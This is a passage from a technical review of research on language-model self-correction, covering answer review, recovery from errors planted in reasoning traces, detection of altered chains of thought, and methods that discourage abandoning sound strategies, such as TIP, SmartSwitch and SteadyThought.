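The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion comes from competition mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, improve it, and then check it under a separate prompt that told it to grade strictly and not fix anything. The model then revised the proof to address the listed errors and gaps, and the cycle repeated. Huang and Yang accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, and without tools, this loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International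 Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one themselves, they scored between 21% and 38%.

Some of the gain probably comes from extra computation. Gemini nearly always used up its thinking budget on the first attempt, and each later step gave it a new one. The low accuracy of the first attempts also helped, because there were few right answers to damage. But these results required the models to recognise a good proof, which they did far better with a separate, demanding check than by choosing one from 32.

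Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the benefit of reviewing an answer depends on how easy the answer is to check. One of their tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with several independent attempts, so part of the gains may come from having a second try. That can't easily explain the results on the formula task, though, because trying again would probably make some right answers wrong.

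*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints 2023 results that show a similar contrast for a method called Self-Refine. GPT-4's score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment rose from 3.8 to 36.2, while its score in mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, are more pessimistic. They compared models with people who revised their answers under the same conditions. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on the same questions and fell from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about time. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 had similar results. People had more errors left to correct on the mathematics questions, but R1 had ample room to improve on the time questions and didn't, so a lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

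When checking is easier than solving, as in the formula task, a model can improve its accuracy by reviewing its own answer. Tao and colleagues argue that rereading can't reduce the model's uncertainty, because the answer contains no outside information about the right one. But the same argument would imply that a chain of thought can't help, since it doesn't add outside information either. A chain of thought improves accuracy because the model works out things that the question implied but that it hadn't yet computed, and a review can do the same.

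Even a small damage rate can outweigh this benefit. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested repeated review on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini. Every other model, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. When GPT-4o-mini was told to verify its answer first, its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2.

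Results for open models vary just as much. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them, including some trained for reasoning. Reviewing their own answers made 20 of 28 models less accurate on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, corrected 130 wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 44 correct ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points.

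Some of the measured gains and losses have little to do with reasoning. If a model runs out of tokens before it states its answer, the scoring software marks it wrong, so a readable second answer looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real changes of answer. For two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, review appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points. Among questions where both answers were readable, the net change was zero in all five tests. The same problem may explain part of Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43%, since both figures are far below that model's usual score.

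The 2023 conclusion is therefore no longer true of language models in general. It still applies in a common case, where an accurate model gives a short answer that is hard to check and is then simply asked to look again. Review is more likely to help when many first answers are wrong and the model can check a solution more reliably than it can produce one.

### Why review is not a test of switching

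In all of these experiments, someone other than the model decides when the review takes place, and the model has a complete answer to examine. Partway through a solution, it has no answer to examine, and often nothing prompts it to reconsider. A model could review finished answers very well and still follow a failing plan until its budget ran out.

A reasoning model's repair rate could also fall even as it got better at deciding when to change course. When a model corrects its course before it answers, the standard experiment counts the success towards the accuracy of its first answers, not its repair rate. A model that became better at this would remove many of the errors it could recognise, and the remaining ones would be harder to repair. In Li's study, the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, but that was five out of 30, too few to establish a pattern. To test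 the decision to change course, researchers have to intervene before the model answers, for example by planting an error in an unfinished reasoning trace.

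## Noticing an error in the middle of a solution

To test whether a model notices an error before it answers, researchers change a step in an unfinished solution or add a false one. They give the altered text to the model as the beginning of its own reply, and the model continues without being told to look for a mistake. The researchers then compare its accuracy with and without the error.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model noticed an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes. The model may build on the wrong step and get a wrong answer, correct the step and get the right answer, or get the right answer without correcting the step. The model corrected the step in 27% of the continuations. A study that counts only final answers measures recovery, which includes cases where the model never used the wrong step.

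The same paper explains why the model has to continue the altered text directly. If it answers in a new turn, it can solve the problem again from the question and ignore the planted error.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested three sets of errors under two conditions. The same error appeared either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered.

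| Set | Items | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as 1 + 1 = 3 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | A mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced into the solution of a school-level word problem |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A genuine mistake from a language model's solution to a mathematics problem |

The blind spot compares the model's accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

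It is zero if the model does equally well in both conditions, and 100% if it recovers only when the error is in the user's message. Across 14 open models that answered without long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Tsui also tested two Claude models, with the following results in percent.

| Model | Set | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
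| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SCLI5 | 82.2 | 69.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K-SC | 88.4 | 32.8 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PRM800K-SC | 38.2 | 8.0 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCLI5 | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K-SC | 97.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K-SC | 87.7 | 57.6 | 34.4 |

The averages are 52.5% for Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet. Sonnet's blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, which it could clearly answer.

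Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model rarely succeeds in either condition. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B got 18.1% right with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own reply. Its blind spot was 89%, but a lack of knowledge could explain most of its failures.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. On the word problems, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, compared with 88% when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 60%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start to do so without a prompt.

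On the trivial questions, a simpler explanation may be that "Wait" makes the model keep writing after a sentence like "The answer is 3", where it would normally end its reply. Every item contained an error, so the experiment measured how many wrong answers "Wait" corrects but not how many right answers it makes wrong.

The name "blind spot" also suggests that models accept text because they wrote it, which the experiment can't establish. When the error is in the user's message, the model replies in a new turn, where it can solve the problem from the beginning. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of the new turn, and makes claims only about the error's role in the conversation.

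The 64.5% is also not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in normal use. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct those errors, but it is unclear how many of the others they could have corrected.

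### Why models leave errors uncorrected

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People usually write example answers without false starts. In five common datasets of such examples, the median answer contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the median numbers of correction words were 30 and 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's reply, but the gap also narrowed because accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message.

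The results for Qwen3 are more convincing because users can turn its long reasoning on and off without changing the model. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with reasoning on. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models generally.

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models' activations at the end of the error differ depending on whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting the activations towards their values for a user's message raised Llama's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

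Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. If a matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the next, the combined effect over T steps is the product

F = J₁ · J₂ · … · J_T

Whether repeated multiplication by F makes disturbances grow or die out depends on its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and the model's later predictions come to agree with it. A correction word with relative strength κ should start a correction if

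κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Two ordinary models with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5% had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22, while two reasoning models with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4% had estimated values of 0.81 and 0.74.

These figures fit the theory, but the argument has serious problems. The theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more. The threshold for κ is then zero or negative, so every correction word should work, and Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in this case. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where by their own theorem there is no blind spot. Their proof also treats an error in the model's reply as a disturbance and an error in the user's message as fixed text, although both were fixed text in Tsui's experiment.

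Petrova and Vejsiu's numbers are also inconsistent. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four language models, but the four individual rates average about 36%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for 14 models. Training on traces that contain corrections remains the better-supported explanation, because Tsui changed the training data and observed the effect.

### How well reasoning models recover

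Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models could recover from an error early in a solution. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operation, and the original model continued. In another condition, the models continued an altered beginning written by a different model. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K for five of the seven models.

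| Model | No planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Llama recovered in many cases without training as a reasoning model, so such training seems to strengthen an ability that larger models already have. QwQ did much worse with another model's text than with its own. Silver and colleagues found that it often didn't begin its usual checking after text in an unfamiliar style. R1 did almost equally well with both kinds of text.

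von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found even better recovery in nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took correct traces, cut each at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and usually altered only the last remaining step. Some changes misled the model, such as a wrong step, an invented fact or the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. Others added irrelevant text or random characters, and two were harmless. The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest did so less often. The two strongest, EXAONE Deep 32B and QwQ-32B, still solved more than 99% of the problems after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

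Recovery took extra tokens. A wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer for most models, and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia made it at least 53% longer for all of them. After a wrong step, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error can't explain the increase.

Von Recum and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut, without introducing an error. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted errors did. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. About 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, compared with 15% in unaltered traces. Like QwQ's trouble with unfamiliar text, this suggests that a model's tendency to check its work depends partly on the style of the preceding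 text.

### Why the results disagree

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They began each model's reasoning with one of four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The larger models could identify unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked whether it addressed the question, but they often failed to abandon it when it appeared in their own trace.

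Differences between the models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested several of the same ones, including DeepSeek's R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The amount and position of the planted text more likely explain it. Von Recum and colleagues usually kept the model's correct start and changed one later step, and they used only problems that all nine models had solved. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own start with planted text, and their wrong solutions ran all the way to a final answer. A model that has only misleading text in its context has to start again, because it has no correct work to go back to.

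The results of von Recum and colleagues also show that unrelated text is especially harmful when it appears early. When they inserted the start of an unrelated line of reasoning 10% of the way into the logic traces, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points, so the models must have failed on at least a fifth of these problems without it. After a wrong step, "Wait" added less than one point because the models already recovered in nearly all cases.

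The studies also measured success differently. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations and counted a problem as solved if at least five were right. If each continuation had an 80% chance of being right, about 94% of problems would count as solved. Yang and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy, where every failure lowers the score.

In Yang and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points when "But wait, let me think again" was added after wrong solutions and complete traces about an altered question. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. The much larger effect Tsui found was in models that rarely used such words on their own and had a shorter piece of text to reconsider.

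### Kinds of error and model size

Larger models usually recover better from wrong calculations. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) altered partial solutions to GSM8K problems in five ways and measured how often 13 models completed them correctly.

| Change to the partial solution | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 18.0 |
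| A switch to different units | 8.6 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0.4 |

When the solution contained a wrong calculation, Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 96% to 61%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained a point. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used 100 problems for each change, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Model size mattered much less for the other changes, though the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Some losses from changing the units may not be reasoning errors, because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

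The models seem to have received these partial solutions as text to complete, not as their own earlier reasoning. Gemini's output, for example, mentioned a typo in "the partial solution". The 61% for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 65% that Tsui measured for the same model when the error was in the user's message, and far above the 2% when the error was in the model's own reply. The good results of the newest models may therefore overstate how well they recover from errors in their own reasoning.

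Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size when they inserted a piece of unrelated reasoning, one-tenth of a full trace. The smallest R1-Distill model they tested was then about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. A more capable model has a better chance of spotting a wrong calculation because it contradicts the numbers next to it, but unrelated reasoning may contain no contradiction, and larger models were more likely to continue it.

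### Detecting an altered trace

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone had tampered with their reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. They left half of the reasoning traces unaltered and altered each of the others by deleting its second half, replacing it with another model's trace, paraphrasing it or inserting an irrelevant sentence.

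Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models generally did only slightly better, and many of the differences from 50% weren't statistically significant. They had been warned about possible tampering, and in early tests without a warning, they did no better than chance. On the general knowledge questions, they were about as good at detecting changes in another model's traces as in their own.

Even given that a single step had changed, the models had trouble locating the change. They found paraphrased or deleted steps in only a few percent of the general knowledge traces. The exception was an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which they located in 42.5% to 89.5% of these traces. In a separate test of whether they could detect tampering, their accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was related to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning.

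A model could fail to notice that its trace was replaced and still correct every mistake in the replacement. A paraphrased trace can be entirely correct, and another model's trace may be better than the original. In some of the successful cases, Qwen found a real inconsistency, such as reasoning that supported one answer option followed by a conclusion that named another.

The results suggest that these models can't reliably identify their own reasoning. To notice trouble, they have to find something wrong in the content. This is another reason to doubt that the blind spot comes from models recognising their own writing, although Napa and colleagues tested reasoning models, which mostly don't have the blind spot. We don't know whether the strongest closed models would do better, because their developers don't let outside researchers edit their chains of thought.

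### Correct work that leads nowhere

A planted error usually creates a detectable flaw, such as a line that contradicts the question or an earlier step. A failing plan may contain no such flaw, so a model can check every step and still not notice that the plan will not solve the problem.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to numbers and operations were low-level errors, and suggest that errors affecting the whole direction of a solution would test backtracking better. Some of Tsui's word problems come closer to such a test because they contain planning errors, such as choosing the wrong operation. But a model can still find that kind of error by comparing the plan with the question, a check that would not catch a valid plan that is merely too long.

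The unrelated reasoning in Yang and colleagues' experiment is the nearest equivalent, since its steps may be correct and still contribute nothing to the answer. They examined 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short passage of this reasoning. The model continued the unrelated reasoning in 28 of them. It re-evaluated its work in 29, but checked only individual steps and did not detect that it was solving the wrong problem. Rereading the question would have revealed this error, but an unworkable plan for the right question has no such clear sign.

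## Abandoning a sound strategy too early

A model that can't tell whether its plan is working may also drop a plan that would have succeeded. Underthinking means dropping such a plan before developing it far enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They mainly studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

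### How the study identified abandoned strategies

Wang and colleagues read QwQ's traces and collected phrases that signal a new direction, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama 3.3 70B to find such phrases in every trace and classify each as a real change of direction or just a habit of style. They called the text between two real changes a thought, which can be smaller than a strategy.

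On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. In two conventional models, wrong and right answers didn't differ significantly in length.

Frequent switching in a wrong answer could mean that the model found a sound idea and left it, or that it never understood the problem and tried one hopeless idea after another. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues used two models distilled from R1 as judges. Given the problem, the correct answer and one thought, each judge rated its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it the top rating. By this measure, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

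Wang and colleagues checked the judges on the final thoughts of 90 QwQ traces, where the final answer showed whether the thought was right. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones, so they accepted about 18% of the incorrect thoughts as correct. This matters because a wrong answer can contain many thoughts, and one trace in the paper has 25. If the judges' errors were independent, a trace with six incorrect thoughts would appear to contain a correct one 70% of the time (1 − 0.818⁶ = 0.70).

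Many of the abandoned thoughts may well have been sound, but the 70% figure is weak evidence that they were. The judges' errors on a single problem are probably related, and their error rate on early thoughts may be different. The judges also knew the correct answer, which makes it easier to see where an idea could lead.

### The underthinking score

The underthinking score measures how much of each wrong answer came after the first correct thought:

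ξ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the i-th one, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer contains no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer adds zero.

In the paper's example, QwQ first identifies two equations as ellipses and works out that setting them equal would give their common points. It drops this approach after 411 tokens, goes through 24 more thoughts, and ends with a guess after 7,681 tokens. The score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

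More accurate models don't always have lower scores. R1 was more accurate than QwQ on both the 2024 AIME and the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions. Its score was lower than QwQ's on the AIME, 37.0% against 65.0%, but higher on the MATH-500 problems, 65.4% against 58.2%.

The score depends heavily on how long the model continues after leaving the correct thought. If QwQ had made its guess 411 tokens after dropping the ellipses, the same mistake would have scored only 0.5. A model can also score high without abandoning anything important. If it returns to the sound strategy later but makes a calculation error near the end, everything after the first correct thought still counts as wasted.

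Because the score covers only wrong answers, it also leaves out every switch that helped the model reach a correct one. Suppose switching early on 100 problems makes a model miss 10 it would have solved and solve 30 it would have missed. The model gains 20 correct answers overall, but the score can reflect the 10 losses and not the 30 gains.

### Penalising switch words

Wang and colleagues' remedy, the thought switching penalty or TIP, makes switch words less likely while a thought is still short. A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits. TIP changes the logit z of token v at position t as follows:

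ẑ = z − α, if v is a switch word and t < Ψ + β

ẑ = z, otherwise

Ψ is the position where the current thought began, α is the strength of the penalty, and β is the number of tokens for which it lasts. Wang and colleagues tried different settings on 60 older AIME problems. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8%, and they chose the most accurate setting, α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 20. If "alternatively" had a 50% chance of coming next, the penalty would reduce that chance to about 5%.

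The table shows the results, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. GPQA Diamond is the set of science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy without TIP (%) | Accuracy with TIP (%) | Switch words without TIP | Switch words with TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 (hardest) | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
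| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switch words. On GPQA, QwQ used about two-thirds fewer switch words but gained only 1.5 points. If early switching were a main cause of failure, one would expect the gains to match the reductions more closely. R1's accuracy fell to 72.4% when it was simply told to complete every idea.

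QwQ's underthinking score on the AIME also fell, from 40.6% to 35.8%. This version of the score counts every right answer as zero, so most of the drop comes from the higher accuracy. Among wrong answers alone, the average fell only from about 66% to 64%.

Later tests found smaller gains. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested TIP on four reasoning models, whose average gains across four benchmarks ranged from almost nothing to 1.8 points. On the 2024 AIME, TIP lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 58.3%.

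TIP penalizes switching equally whether the current strategy is good or bad, but some switches are worth making, as in the earlier example of a missed milestone. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) likewise shows that switching after a failed attempt helps if the failure suggests the current approach is worse than the alternatives.

### Judging a thought before dropping it

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to block only the switches that abandon a promising idea. When the model writes a phrase such as "let me try another approach", the software pauses it and sends the preceding thought to a process reward model, a separate model trained to score intermediate reasoning steps. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the start of the new thought, adds a sentence saying that the old idea is promising and should be explored further, and lets the model continue. Otherwise the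 switch goes ahead. The software intervenes at most three times per problem.

In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B used 31,812 tokens and 126 thoughts on a geometry problem and got it wrong. When run with SmartSwitch, it was about to drop an idea about the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of a triangle's sides. The reward model gave the idea a score of 0.711, so the software sent QwQ back to it, and QwQ solved the problem in 22,580 tokens.

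Zhang and colleagues report gains for five models of 4.1 to 11.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 10.0 to 23.3 points on the 2025 AIME. The choice of thoughts seems to matter. When the software intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the smallest model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. With the chosen reward model, accuracy rose to 36.7%, but with three others it reached only 21.1% to 24.8%.

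The results also depend on the exact threshold, as these percentages of right answers on the 2024 AIME show.

| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
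| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 |

With the threshold at 0.69 or 0.71, three of the five models did worse than with no intervention, and the other two gained at most about a point. This may be partly because the reward model's scores are close together. The paper's first two worked examples give five scores, all between 0.705 and 0.712, so a threshold of 0.71 would have prevented three of those five interventions. But it is hard to see why moving the threshold in either direction would give identical results for every model.

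Chance probably explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues describe their figures as averages over 32 responses per problem, yet every SmartSwitch score in the table corresponds to solving a whole number of the 30 AIME problems. Averages over 32 responses would rarely come out that way, so the scores may come from single runs. In a single run, a gain of seven points means solving two more problems. They also compare thresholds on the same problems they use for the main results. The method is reasonable, but its real benefit is probably much smaller than reported.

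### Training a model to persist

SteadyThought, from October 2026, trains the model, so the method needs no penalty or reward model when the model solves new problems. Peng and colleagues began with each model's own solutions to 1,051 olympiad-level problems.

They looked for switches at paragraph breaks. A break counts as a switch if the next paragraph opens with a phrase such as "another method", or if the model's entropy is high on both sides of the break. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

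H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. Peng and colleagues set the threshold for each model so that at least 80% of the detected breaks in a sample were real changes of direction. In one case, measuring entropy helped detect a switch from reasoning about angles to using coordinates, which the model's output stated without any of the listed phrases.

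Each thought then goes back to the model with the question but without the rest of the trace. The software blocks words that often introduce a switch, such as "wait", "but" and "another", and the model has to continue to a final answer. If the answer is correct, the new continuation becomes the preferred text and the rest of the original trace the rejected text. Between 12% and 14% of thoughts produced a usable pair, which gave each model roughly 1,800 to 2,100 pairs.

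Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(b · [ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] − m)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a text after reading the question and the thought. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b and m are constants. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Averaging per token keeps the comparison from depending too much on length, since the preferred text is usually much shorter.

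The table gives averages over MATH-500, the 2024 AIME, GSM8K and the coding benchmark LiveCode.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain in points | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4 | 57.3 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2 | 84.2 | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7 | 82.0 | 2.3 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9 | 87.8 | 2.9 | 20.4 |

The models seem to have learned to do more than avoid certain English words. Although Peng and colleagues trained them on English problems, the two smaller models also improved on a Chinese mathematics test, using 38% and 58% fewer tokens and scoring 3.5 and 2.4 points higher.

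Such training might also make a model persist with bad strategies. To test this, Peng and colleagues collected first thoughts that another model had judged wrong and let the trained and untrained models continue from them. Training raised the share of right answers from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, so the trained models were at least as good at recovering from a bad start.

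It is less clear whether the accuracy gains come from fewer abandoned strategies. Peng and colleagues limited every answer to 14,336 tokens, and the untrained models averaged about 9,000 to 11,000 on the AIME. Some traces must have hit the limit, so a shorter trace could score better just because it reached an answer. The paper's own example fits this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B found the right values for a polynomial problem but kept checking and re-deriving them until it hit the limit. This was more a failure to stop after a sound strategy had worked than a case of abandoning one too early.

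Most of Qwen3-8B's average gain also comes from LiveCode, where its accuracy rose by 11.4 points. TIP and two other methods that indiscriminately discourage switching or reflection raised its accuracy there by 8.5 to 11.6 points, so a model doesn't need to learn which thoughts deserve more work to achieve that gain.

### Do switches cause the failures?

Problem difficulty could explain the link between switching and wrong answers even if switching did no harm. Wang and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested produced more thoughts on harder MATH-500 problems, and harder problems also lead to more wrong answers.

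Wang and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers can't rule out the possibility that harder problems lead to both more switching and more errors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. A model switches 5 times on each easy problem and gets 90% right, and it switches 20 times on each hard problem and gets 20% right. Its right answers then average 7.7 switches and its wrong answers 18.3, even though right and wrong answers to problems of the same difficulty have the same number of switches. In the abstract of their published version, they say only that frequent switching "correlates with" incorrect responses.

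Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled 10 answers to each of 150 problems from two small R1-Distill models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On average, the wrong answers to a problem were 5,541 tokens longer than the right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion one. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why wrong answers are longer.

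However, accuracy can rise with answer length before it falls. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) ranked 10 answers to each question by length. For two 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy peaked among the four shortest answers and then fell. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Su and colleagues use "underthink" for answers that are too short for a hard question, so their results don't measure how often models abandon sound strategies.

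The length of a trace is only a rough measure of how often the model switched strategy. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counted explicit changes of strategy, among other signals, in 960 traces that a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote for AIME problems. Incorrect traces contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length. But traces of similar length can come from problems of different difficulty, so difficulty could still explain the difference.

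Even on a single problem, failure may cause switching. A model that happens to start badly has more reason to change course and is less likely to succeed. Once it reaches an answer with high confidence, it stops, while an unsuccessful attempt continues and accumulates more switches. Consistent with this, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that wrong traces on the 2024 AIME contained about 3.9 clusters of repeated backtracking, compared with about 1.2 in correct traces, and were more likely to start new clusters near the end.

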